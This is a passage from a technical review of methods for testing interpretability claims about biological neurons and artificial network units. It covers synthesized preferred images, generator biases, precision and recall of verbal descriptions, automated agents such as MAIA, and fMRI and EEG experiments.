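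For example, one compact model preferred small dots. Four of its filters respond to the curved corners of a dot, and their outputs overlap only when the dot is small. Two others lower the response to long edges, such as those of a large dot. The researchers also showed the monkeys artificial images of dots and found real V4 neurons that behaved like dot detectors. Neither a penalty nor a generator shaped these images, so they provide a more independent check than another synthesized image would.

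Cowley and colleagues tested synthesized images on 78 neurons in two monkeys. The images evoked about 2.5 times the average response to random photographs, while the best of 500,000 photographs, as ranked by the compact models, evoked about 2.4 times. The models had predicted a larger advantage for the synthesized images, and the researchers conclude that the models were overconfident about images unlike photographs.

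Willeke and colleagues did find that MEIs excited neurons more than photographs did, but they screened only 5,000 photographs, and a search through 100 times as many might have found some that matched the MEIs. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as the use of color.

If a photograph excites a neuron as much as the synthesized image, anything found only in the synthesized image isn't necessary for a strong response. Comparing the two can therefore help separate the neuron's preferences from the model's additions. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* shows images optimized for V4 neurons from several random starts next to the highest-ranked of 1.2 million photographs. Both sets contain curved contours, textures and eye-like shapes. But a digital twin ranked the photographs, so a preference that exists only in the twin could appear in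 both sets.

In a stricter test, Cowley and colleagues made small changes to ordinary photographs, altering each pixel by about 4% of its range on average. Versions designed to excite a neuron evoked 84% more activity than the originals, and versions designed to quiet it evoked 33% less. The two kinds of altered image looked much alike, so their general style can't explain the difference in activity.

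The preprint also compares models with 50, 100 and 200 filters in their early layers. The synthesized images looked similar across these models. However, all the models learned from the same large model, so they could have inherited the same mistakes.

### Two generators on real neurons

Wang and Ponce ran paired searches, one with a texture generator and one with an object generator, that show how much the generator matters when no encoding model is involved. They counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate.

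| Area | Successes with texture generator | Successes with object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Someone who used only the object generator might have concluded that synthesized images don't work in V1. In posterior IT, the final images from the two generators often looked completely different but evoked about equal responses.

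To find out what such pairs have in common, Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the images best predicted a site's firing. The median correlation between maps was 0.13 for two images from the same site and almost zero for images from different sites. They also used an image classifier to measure overall similarity. Pairs from the same site scored 0.414 and unmatched pairs 0.397, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

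That is a small difference, though a measure of overall similarity could easily miss a small shared detail. At one site, both images had an orange-red patch in the same place, but one showed a dark round object and the other a jumble of colors. The researchers think neurons respond to such local details, but they can't rule out that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. They recommend using more than one generator.

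*Beyond Pixels* (2025) describes a search over three-dimensional shapes, which a program renders as images. For model V4 neurons, the rendered images closely resembled diffusion-generated images but had lower predicted responses. The researchers had picked neurons whose earlier MEIs looked like shapes, so the resemblance isn't very surprising.

Changing only the search's starting point is a weaker check. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports images generated with an encoding model for several human brain regions, using five random starts per region. All five images for a face-responsive region had facial features, in different arrangements. So the features weren't an accident of one search, but they could still come from biases in the model, which all five searches shared.

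None of these experiments settles whether two encoding models produce equally good images for a real neuron. To find out, researchers would have to make MEIs with both models and show them to the same neuron in the same session.

### The matching check for an artificial unit

An artificial unit needs no encoding model, which removes one source of distortion. The penalty, the generator and the starting point can still affect the image. A researcher should therefore repeat the visualization with several methods and several starting points for each, give all the images the same contrast, and record how strongly each image activates the unit.

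At least one method should use no generator or diffusion network, since these usually learn from similar photographs and may add the same things to their images. Using only a generator that makes realistic objects would also be a mistake. When Wang and Ponce ran their two generators on artificial units, the texture generator reached higher activations than the object generator in every layer they tested, including the last, where each unit represents a class of object.

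Suppose the results for a supposed fur unit look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Source of the image | Fur | Dog's face | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with blurring | Yes | No | 62 |
| Texture generator | Yes | No | 65 |
| Object generator | Yes | Yes | 48 |
| Best of a million photographs | Yes | Yes | 45 |

Fur appears in every image. The face appears only in the photograph and in the image from a generator that learned to draw whole animals, and the images without a face activate the unit more. The face therefore probably comes from the generator. To check, the researcher can cover the face in the third image and run the network again. If the activation stays near 48, the face contributed little. If it falls to 30, the unit responds to faces too, and the first two methods failed to show it.

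The researcher should also use each generator to synthesize images for other units. If the same shape appears regardless of the unit, as did the patch that Ponce and colleagues noticed, it comes from the generator.

Sometimes several images activate the unit strongly but have nothing obvious in common. The unit may respond to several different things, or to a detail that people overlook. In either case, publishing only one of the images would be misleading.

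## Can a description in words pass the same tests?

Most interpretability claims are sentences, such as "this unit detects eyes". A researcher may look at dozens of images before writing the sentence, but other people will mostly remember and reuse the sentence. It is also broader than the evidence from those images, because it covers every eye, including ones the network has never been given.

A description such as "eyes" should be easy to test, since anyone can find or generate new pictures of eyes. But a person or another network has to judge whether each image fits the description, and judges may disagree about whether a cartoon eye or a car's headlight does.

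### Two ways for a description to be wrong

A unit may stay inactive for inputs that fit its description, or it may respond to inputs that don't. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measure these two errors separately. They read a description as a claim that the unit is active for all inputs that fit and for no others, and they define

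precision = (inputs that fit and activate the unit) / (inputs that fit)

recall = (inputs that fit and activate the unit) / (inputs that activate the unit)

The two error rates are 1 − precision and 1 − recall. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a unit is active for 1,000 of 100,000 photographs, and most of those 1,000 show fur, wool or thick carpet. A researcher looks at the nine photographs that activate it most, which all happen to show dogs, and concludes that the unit detects dog fur. To test this, the researcher generates 20 pictures of dog fur, and all 20 activate the unit.

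However, only 200 of the 100,000 photographs show dog fur. Of these, 190 activate the unit, so the other 810 activations come from photographs of something else. The description passed its test perfectly but doesn't account for 81% of the unit's activations. Testing more pictures of dog fur wouldn't reveal this, because those activations all come from other images.

| Description | Photographs that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
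|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog fur | 200 | 190 | 95% | 19% | 0.32 |
| Fur, wool or thick carpet | 1,050 | 945 | 90% | 94.5% | 0.92 |
| Soft things | 5,000 | 980 | 19.6% | 98% | 0.33 |

A test that uses only photographs that activate the unit will overrate "soft things", which fits 98% of them. Adding a few random photographs as a control doesn't help much. Only about 4% of all photographs show soft things that leave the unit inactive, so a random sample of five will contain none of them 81% of the time. "Dog fur" and "soft things" have nearly the same F1, although the first is limited by recall and the second by precision, so it is better to publish precision and recall than F1 alone.

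Testing near misses, which are inputs just inside or just outside the description's boundary, reveals such errors much faster. Cats and sheepskin rugs fall just outside "dog fur", so if they activate the unit, that description is too narrow. The description "soft things" is too broad if pillows and whipped cream, which fall just inside it, don't activate the unit.

### Describing neurons in V1 and V4

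*Letting the neural code speak* tests descriptions of neurons in macaque V1 and V4 using digital twins. The researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and kept the 15 with the highest predicted response for each neuron. For neurons with enough baseline activity to be suppressed, they also kept the 15 with the lowest.

Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that handles text and images, described each photograph in a paragraph detailed enough for someone to recreate it. It then read the 15 paragraphs and wrote a hypothesis about which visual features the photographs shared. The researchers had it compare paragraphs instead of photographs because such models are better at comparing many paragraphs than many images. To check that the paragraphs kept the important details, the researchers used an image generator, Imagen 4.0, to create new images from them. The new images resembled the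 original photographs much more than they resembled random ones.

For the test itself, Gemini turned each hypothesis into 15 varied prompts, and Imagen drew an image from each. The researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled each image and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response. They then took the best image for each neuron and calculated where it would rank among the 1.2 million photographs. For comparison, they ran the same spatial search on random photographs. These are the percentages of neurons for which an image reached the target:

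| Area and type of description | Neurons | Target | Images from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 205 | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, exciting | 205 | Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | 438 | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | Bottom 1% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

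The main limitation is that the verification was only in silico, and no monkey saw the generated images. The same digital twin was used to select the photographs behind each description and then to evaluate the result. The researchers add that Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin's core probably learned from similar photographs, so their outputs may match one another better than they match the neuron's responses.

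The target is also fairly easy to reach. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 photographs, while each description came from the top 15. An image can therefore reach the target and still evoke a much weaker response than those 15. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest comparing the responses directly.

The random baseline looks too low for a fair comparison. The best of 15 random photographs has a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of falling in the top 5%, even without a spatial search. The reported 8.8% suggests that fewer tries were allowed for the random photographs than for the generated images. The V4 results would hold up against a stricter baseline, since 84.4% of neurons reached the top 1%, compared with 14% expected from the best of 15 random photographs. But the 56.6% for suppression in V1 is hardly better than 54%. The 47.8% that reached the bottom 1% is better evidence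 that these descriptions contain some information.

The spatial search also hides errors in orientation. It tries every rotation because the image generator can't reliably draw an edge at a given angle, so a description that gave the wrong orientation for a V1 neuron could still pass.

Random photographs can't show whether a description is specific to its neuron, because images with one bold, clear object might excite many V4 neurons. It would be more informative to show each neuron the images generated for other neurons, as Willeke and colleagues did with MEIs.

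Another analysis partly fills this gap. The researchers measured how similar each pair of neurons' predicted responses were, once for the original photographs and once for the generated images. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1, which would not have happened if the generated images had excited all neurons alike. The descriptions therefore preserve some of the differences between neurons, but they lose a lot, especially in V1.

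The test measures something like precision, but generously, because it counts only the best image. Nobody measured recall, which would require taking photographs that excite a neuron to various degrees and counting how many fit its description.

### Testing descriptions on people in a scanner

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, tested descriptions in words against brain responses. They measured three people's responses to language with a scanner that records activity in voxels, cubes of tissue 2.6 millimeters across. Each person had listened to about 20 hours of stories, and the researchers had fitted encoding models that predict each voxel's response from the activations of a large language model.

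To describe a voxel, the researchers searched for the phrases of up to three words with the highest predicted responses. They used GPT-4 to generate themes that these phrases might share, such as food preparation. They then generated new phrases for each theme and kept the theme whose phrases had the highest predicted responses.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories of 17 paragraphs, with each paragraph about a different voxel's theme, and the same people read them in the scanner. The researchers compared each voxel's response to the paragraph about its theme with its average response to the other paragraphs. This is a better control than random photographs, because a voxel that responds to any lively story would show no difference.

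Of the 51 voxels tested, 41 responded more to their own paragraph. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that the largest achievable increase was between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels, so the average increase was very roughly 30% to 50% of what was possible.

The other ten voxels show that a test using only a model can miss that model's errors. The encoding models had predicted that each voxel would respond more to its own paragraph, and the paragraphs matched their themes well. Antonello and colleagues conclude that the failures came mostly from errors in the encoding models.

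These voxels were also unusually promising. The researchers started with 500 well-predicted voxels per person and kept the 40 for which encoding models built on two different language models agreed best. They then picked 17 by hand to get a variety of themes. The paragraphs worked better for voxels on which the two models agreed more. In a later experiment on small regions of prefrontal cortex, they tested every region whose description was stable enough and fell into one of four common categories. The stories significantly raised activity in 47 of 73 regions in one person and 21 of 128 in another.

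The researchers also tried something close to a near-miss test. Three brain regions are known to respond to places, and each region's description, such as "scenes and settings", also drove the other two. They therefore looked for descriptions that should drive only one region. "Location names" worked for one region and "unappetizing foods" for another, but "spatial positioning and directions" still drove all three.

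"Unappetizing foods" is a strange description for a region called the parahippocampal place area. It may well distinguish the region from its neighbors, but someone who knew only this description would have a poor idea of what the region responds to. A description that separates two regions can be quite different from one that summarizes either.

Other descriptions are probably too narrow. One voxel's theme was birthdays, but Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the brain is specifically for birthdays. They think the voxel is more likely to respond to social gatherings. A story about a wedding might settle this, but one about a birthday party couldn't, because it fits both descriptions.

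They also checked how much a single description leaves out. For each voxel, they looked for the yes-or-no question about the text whose answer best predicted the response. On average, the best question predicted responses only about half as well as the full encoding model. When they gave some voxels two different descriptions and wrote paragraphs for both, usually only one description's paragraphs raised the response. This suggests that many voxels respond to several things and that it is hard to describe more than one of them correctly.

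The fluency of a sentence decoded from neurons is no evidence that the sentence is true. Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Can neurons speak?*, converted spikes from mouse visual cortex into the input format of an image-captioning model, which then described the movie the mouse was watching. The model writes a fluent sentence even when the data come from a single neuron. But with neurons from V1, its captions matched the movie better than random captions only when it received data from about 30 neurons or more, and other visual areas needed 50 to 100.

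### Scoring descriptions of artificial units

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both the writing and the scoring of descriptions for units in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages in which a unit was active and wrote a short description. It then used the description to predict the unit's activation for each word of some passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers have since scored features of sparse autoencoders in a similar way.

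OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that most of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the unit responded to them.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the unit and checked whether those words fit the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One unit described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another.

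This test counted any activation above zero, which may be too strict. Some of the misses may be weak activations that Bills and colleagues never set out to explain. But the zero threshold wouldn't explain the low precision, because a unit that detects days of the week should respond at least weakly to "Thursday".

The simulation score couldn't detect many of these errors because it used only ten passages per unit, five from those that activated the unit most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the description can get a perfect score even though its precision is 50%. Across the 300 descriptions, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, but all of them had high simulation scores, which makes a relationship harder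 to detect.

Vague wording is another problem. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One reads "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves unclear whether a response to "1995" would count against it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a more formal language, such as computer code, may be better for explanations.

They also swapped activations between inputs to test whether the described units affect what the model writes. For most tasks, swapping units chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than swapping random units. Swapping units chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect. Swapping some units' activations can therefore change the model's output, but the descriptions mostly didn't identify those units.

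### Which scores detect which errors

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways to score a description. They started with units for which they had a good description and labels that show which inputs fit it. To imitate a description that is too narrow, they deleted half of the positive labels at random. To imitate one that is too broad, they added random false labels until there were twice as many positives. A useful score should fall in both cases. The table gives the percentage of units for which it did, averaged over tests on vision and language models:

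| Score | Falls when too narrow | Falls when too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, half top inputs and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, ordinary random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Correlation works well, but it fails when half the sample comes from the top of the unit's range, as in the simulation score. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores on units with known functions, correlation on an ordinary sample was also best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones.

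Most of the failures come from units that are rarely active. If a feature is active for one input in a thousand, the description "never active" is correct 99.9% of the time. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, whose features are rarely active. A random sample has to be very large to contain enough active inputs, so people are tempted to add the inputs that activate the feature most.

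A score that passes these checks still isn't enough to validate a description. The false labels are random rather than near misses, though Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results using real broader categories. Heap and colleagues also found that descriptions can score well even for a network with random weights.

Even a good score can mislead if the inputs are too easy to classify. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model describes each feature after seeing up to five of the inputs that activate it most. The model then tries to distinguish other activating inputs from random ones and is scored by F1. The researchers call this a lightweight check. In the invented example, the description "soft things" would typically get an F1 of about 0.97 on five activating photographs and five random inactive ones, but its F1 on all 100,000 photographs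 is 0.33.

### Agents that design their own tests

The Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA) can make its own near misses. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built it from a version of GPT-4 that accepts images (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024). It can retrieve the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation for each. If a unit seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA might compare a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, or replace the bow tie with a plain shirt.

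The researchers ran MAIA on 100 units in each of three vision networks. To score each description, they had GPT-4 write seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. Images that fit MAIA's descriptions activated the units more than images that fit an older program's descriptions, and often about as much as images that fit human experts' descriptions.

The neutral images were a much easier test than the ones MAIA can make during its own experiments. For the description "intricate masks", the neutral prompts included a red bus and a field of flowers. If the unit responded to all faces, this description would probably still pass, but a painted face without a mask would reveal the error. The score is also essentially a difference in average activation, a measure that Oikarinen and colleagues found often fails to detect descriptions that are too narrow. They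 recommend using generated inputs to measure precision and existing data to measure recall, as Huang and colleagues did.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial units with known answers, including some that respond to either of two things and some that respond to a dog only if it appears with a leash. In 73% of comparisons, human judges thought MAIA's description was closer to the correct answer than the older program's, and in 53% they thought it was closer than a human expert's. But this comparison shows only which description is better, and both may be wrong.

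MAIA sometimes looks for evidence that fits its first guess, or draws conclusions from very few images. As a partial safeguard, it can use a separate GPT-4 instance, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe the results. The image tools also make mistakes. If the prompt specifies a dog without a bow tie but the editor leaves the bow tie in place, the unit's response will seem to count against a correct description.

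Later projects have kept the approach. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a modified version of MAIA's tools, including one that edits images to change a chosen feature. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label sparse autoencoder features, instructing it to run small experiments and prompting it to conclude after 25 rounds. An agent that stops when its confidence is high may never try an image that would disprove its description, so someone else should choose the final test.

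To run that test on the supposed fur unit, a researcher could draw 200 photographs at random from all those that activate the unit, not just those that activate it most strongly. Judges who don't know the activations would decide which ones fit the description. If 38 do, recall is about 19%, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. To measure precision, the researcher would collect photographs that fit the description, including unusual ones such as wet or closely shaved dogs, and count how many activate the unit. Edited pairs, such as the same dog with fur and with smooth skin, would show whether the fur itself makes the difference.

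The researcher also has to say what counts as active. "Dog fur" might be a good description of the 100 photographs that activate the unit most and a bad one of the other 900. In that case, it would be more accurate to say that the unit responds most strongly to dog fur and more weakly to other fur, wool and thick carpet. The researcher should then test each part of that description on photographs from the matching range of activation.

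## How far results extend beyond the neurons that were tested

A description that passes every test for one neuron can still be useless for the neuron next to it. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a whole brain area from a few dozen or a few hundred neurons. They often choose neurons that respond reliably and whose responses their models predict well.

### Which neurons get tested

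Walker and Sinz recorded more than 10,000 neurons and showed mice the MEIs of 750. Willeke and colleagues modeled 1,244 neurons in V4 and tested 55. Franke, Willeke and colleagues computed color MEIs for 5,610 neurons in the V1 of six mice but tested only 150 in closed loop (*State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, 2022).

These 150 neurons are still informative, because Franke and colleagues drew them at random from the neurons that responded reliably to repeated photographs. More than 65% of them responded more strongly to their own MEI than to any of the other 149, while fewer than 1% would do so by chance. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about 8 percentage points, so MEIs would probably also work for most of the other reliable neurons in the same recordings.

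But the sample can't show how well MEIs work for unreliable neurons. If s is the share of neurons above the reliability threshold and q is the success rate among the rest, then

overall success rate = 0.65·s + q·(1 − s)

Suppose 40% of the neurons are above the threshold. Nobody measured q, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 26% to 86%.

Some neurons miss the threshold because their noise variance is high. Their preferences may be ordinary but hard to measure. Others miss it because photographs hardly drive them, so their signal variance is low. If such a neuron responds to a pattern that photographs rarely contain, a synthesized image would be especially useful. But the model has almost no strong responses to learn from, and the threshold excludes the neuron from the test.

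The success rate is probably lower among the untested neurons. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) studied six people and found that images chosen to maximize a brain region's activity worked better where the encoding model was more accurate. In generative causal testing, descriptions worked for 41 of 51 carefully selected voxels but only 68 of 201 less strictly selected regions of prefrontal cortex.

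Interpretability researchers also select units when they illustrate a method with a dozen striking ones. Others can at least apply the same reliability threshold, whereas they may disagree about which units are striking. It isn't clear how much this selection distorts the results. Borowski and colleagues found that people did not do significantly better on units that earlier work had singled out as easy to interpret. But only about 0.3% of the 307,200 automated descriptions of GPT-2 XL's units scored at least 0.8, so anyone who saw only those would get a badly wrong impression of the rest.

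When a layer has too many units to test them all, researchers can test a random sample to estimate what share would pass. If 45 of 60 randomly chosen units pass, about 75% of the layer probably would, give or take 11 percentage points. A dozen hand-picked units that all pass don't support such an estimate.

### When the animal's state changes the preferred image

Franke and colleagues' main finding was that a neuron's preferred image can change within seconds. Their mice stood on a treadmill and looked at photographs in ultraviolet and green, the colors mouse eyes are most sensitive to. The model received each image along with the mouse's running speed, its pupil size and how quickly the pupil was changing. This let the researchers compute one MEI for a quiet mouse with a small pupil and another for a running mouse with a large one.

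The MEI's color shifted toward ultraviolet when the mouse was active, but its pattern hardly changed. In four of the six mice, the shift was already present a second after the mouse became active.

The researchers checked these model predictions by recording responses to sparse noise, a standard stimulus for mapping receptive fields. They averaged the patterns that made each neuron respond and found the same color shift, although in the front part of V1 it appeared only when they compared more extreme pupil sizes. This is good evidence for the shift, though it comes from a different kind of stimulus than the MEIs.

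Experiments with eye drops showed that running shifts the neurons' preferences toward ultraviolet by widening the pupils. When the researchers widened the pupils of quiet mice, the same shift occurred. When they narrowed the pupils, running no longer produced the shift, although it still raised the neurons' activity. A wide pupil can let in ten times as much light as a narrow one, so vision switches from rods, which are sensitive to green, to cones, many of which are sensitive to ultraviolet. The change therefore starts in the eye, before any signal reaches V1.

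This can be a problem for a model that doesn't take the animal's state into account. Suppose a neuron responds to a green and an ultraviolet version of the same pattern as follows (the numbers are made up):

| Version | Quiet | Active | Average if active 20% of the time | Average if active 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20 | 22 | 20.4 | 21 |
| Ultraviolet | 10 | 40 | 16 | 25 |

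A model fitted without the mouse's behavioral state would learn roughly the average across states. Its MEI would be green for a mouse that ran 20% of the time and ultraviolet for one that ran half the time, even if the two mice had identical neurons.

*Brain State-Dependent Modulation of Thalamic Visual Processing by Cortico-Thalamic Feedback* (Reinhold, Resulaj and Scanziani, 2023) describes another such change. Neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals to the cortex respond much more strongly to rapidly changing stimuli when the animal is alert. But Franke and colleagues note that the orientation preferences of visual neurons typically stay the same whether an animal is quiet or active.

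Responses can also change over days. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* (2021) reports that responses in mouse V1 drifted between sessions, by an amount that depended on the stimulus. Pupil size and eye movements, tracked in four mice, didn't explain the difference between stimuli. The usual identity check compares a neuron's responses to photographs, so it could miss drift in the neuron's responses to synthesized images.

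A claim about a neuron should therefore state the test conditions. For example, "reliable V1 neurons in quiet mice prefer green at this screen brightness" may well be true, while shortening it to "V1 neurons prefer green" is misleading. Readers of the more specific claim also know what to vary in the next experiment.

Programs usually resize images and adjust their brightness before an image classifier receives them. This could affect a unit's apparent preferences much as pupil size affects a mouse neuron's, even though a trained classifier has no states of alertness and its weights stay fixed. In a language model, the earlier text plays a similar role, since the same word can activate a unit after one passage and not after another. A claim about a language model unit should at least name the model version and the kind of text tested.

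### Images made for one group of people and shown to another

A test on a brain region can't confirm a claim about a single neuron. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), for example, measures changes in blood oxygen instead of spikes, so a region's response reflects the activity of a huge number of neurons. Suppose half the neurons in a region respond to eyes and half to mouths. The region would respond most strongly to a face with both, even though no neuron in it detects whole faces.

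Unlike single neurons, brain regions have counterparts in other people's brains, so researchers can use some people's responses to make an image and then test it on others.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, did this for five regions. They fitted an encoding model to responses to two hours of movie clips, using features from 21 layers of the image classifier Inception V3. Each region's model was a weighted sum of these features. Before optimizing an image, they subtracted the average weights of the five regions, so the search favored whatever set the target region apart:

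score(x) = f(x) · (z − z̄)

Here f(x) contains the network's features for image x, z contains the region's standardized weights, and z̄ is the average over the five regions.

In one study, researchers made images from four people's predicted responses and showed them to four other people. V3 (an early visual area), the extrastriate body area (EBA) and the fusiform face area (FFA) each responded significantly more to images made for that region than to images made for the other regions. A region that responds to scenes also responded more to its own images, but the difference was not significant.

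The paper gives no numerical effect sizes, only the threshold for significance, t(18) > 2.101. The 18 degrees of freedom imply 20 responses per comparison, so a difference had to be at least 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. The three significant effects were therefore large, and the test could have missed a fairly large effect in the scene region.

But this was an easy test to pass, because the images made for the face area contained parts of faces, and a face area would be expected to respond more to those than to images made for a scene area. Unlike the 2019 mouse experiment, the study didn't compare its images with the best photographs.

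Gu and colleagues tested both photographs and synthesized images on six new people. They chose the photographs and synthesized the images using an average of encoding models from eight other people, each of whom had viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Images of both kinds that were predicted to evoke the most activity did evoke more than images predicted to have an average effect. In the face and body regions they targeted, synthesized images did about as well as photographs. Photographs did better in a region that responds to written words, probably because the image generator couldn't produce readable text.

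### Images made for one person

If people's brains differ, an image made for one person should work better for that person than for others. Gu and colleagues tested this in a second session with the same six people. For each person, they combined the eight original models, weighting them to fit that person's responses from the first session, and used the combination to synthesize images for FFA1, the first part of the fusiform face area.

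In FFA1, people's responses to images made for them were not significantly higher than their responses to images made for others. In three later face regions, responses to their own images were significantly higher, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a normalized scale. Choosing photographs for each person brought no such benefit in any region. This is rather weak evidence that personalizing images helps, but the researchers had only about 2% as much data for each new person as for the original eight, so better models might produce a larger effect.

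Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, report more striking individual differences, but these come from models. They synthesized 1,000 images for each of six brain regions in each of eight people, then used a second encoding model to choose the best 50. One person's best images resembled each other more than they resembled another person's, but nobody showed the images to the people they were made for. Using a second model guards against mistakes peculiar to the first, but both were trained on the same people's recordings and could share other mistakes.

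Chen and colleagues scanned six new people, using images meant to raise or lower activity in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. These images came from a model averaged over the original eight people, so they weren't personalized. The images meant to raise activity, mostly emotional faces, evoked more activity than neutral photographs but no more than the best photographs. Those meant to lower activity evoked slightly less than neutral photographs, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.088), whereas photographs chosen to lower activity did so significantly.

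Both kinds of synthesized image also evoked more activity than their photographic counterparts in V4 and nearby areas. Chen and colleagues suspect that the generated images' bright colors and textures caused this. If so, people who compare synthesized images with photographs may partly be measuring responses to the generator's style.

The statistics in the two studies support different kinds of generalization. Chen and colleagues averaged the six people's responses before testing for differences between images. Their result should therefore hold for similar images, but it is less clear whether it would hold for other people. Gu and colleagues' statistical model accounts for differences between people but not between individual images, and they warn that their results may not hold for new images.

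### EEG and video

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp, which makes it cheaper than fMRI but much less spatially precise. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to find images that evoke a chosen pattern of EEG activity. Most of their results come from models that predict EEG responses. The best model's predictions correlated with real recordings at about 0.34, not far below the lower estimate of the noise ceiling, 0.39.

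The researchers also tested the method on ten people, who memorized a target image and then viewed a series of others. The program used their EEG responses to choose or generate the next images, and over ten rounds people rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. The researchers report that a similarity score computed from the EEG correlated with these ratings, but they left four of the ten people out of this analysis because of poor recordings. They documented no numerical threshold for excluding people, which makes the correlation hard to trust.

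In a separate experiment, images raised people's ratings of how happy they felt from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program chose these images using the ratings, not the EEG, so the result isn't evidence that anyone can steer brain activity.

The results for video are all predictions so far. In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) used a genetic algorithm to improve text prompts for a video generator, and scored each two-second video with an encoding model. The model predicted that videos made for a motion area would evoke much more activity than their own first frames, and that videos made for FFA would evoke only slightly more. This makes sense, but the same model guided the search and scored the results, so any overestimate would both help a video get selected and inflate its final score. Tang and colleagues say that tests on people are still necessary.

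| Study | Measured in people | Only predicted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Shinkle and Lescroart | Images made from four people's data drove three of five regions in four others | Preferred images for individual voxels |
| Gu and colleagues | Group images drove their target regions, but personalized images had weak effects | None of the main results |
| Chen and colleagues | Images raised amygdala activity but did not significantly lower it | Benefits of personalized images and control of two regions at once |
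| Li and colleagues | EEG feedback led to images that people rated closer to a target | Most results on matching EEG patterns |
| Tang and colleagues | Nothing | All effects of the videos |

### Sentences that drive the language network

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to text. It targeted the language network, a set of regions in the left half of the brain that are active when people read or listen to language. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the network's average response to a sentence from the activations of one layer of GPT-2 XL.

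They ran about 1.8 million existing sentences through this model and chose the 250 with the highest predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch." Then they scanned new people reading the chosen sentences and the original 1,000.

| Test | New participants | Sentences chosen to drive | Sentences chosen to suppress |
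|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of sentence mixed together | 3 | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Kinds of sentence in separate blocks | 4 | +12.9% | −56.6% |

These percentages look large because they are relative to the average response to ordinary sentences, which was small. In the mixed test, the effects were only 0.27 and 0.29 standard deviations of the responses to individual sentences. Still, both effects were in the predicted direction in both tests, with new sentences and new people. This is better evidence of generalization than most of the image experiments provide.

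The model also predicted the new people's responses to individual sentences fairly well, with a correlation of 0.43 against an estimated maximum of 0.62. For ordinary sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30 against a maximum of 0.39, so the model seems to capture about 59% of the explainable variance in responses to them.

The maximum of 0.39 may be too low, because the researchers estimated it by adding noise to their model's own predictions, and real responses may vary more from sentence to sentence than those predictions do. For the first five people, they had used another method and estimated a maximum of 0.56. If we treat each person as a repeat, the usual formula gives a maximum of about 0.46 for three people, and the model's share falls to about 42%. This is only a rough check, because the new people's recordings may have been noisier.

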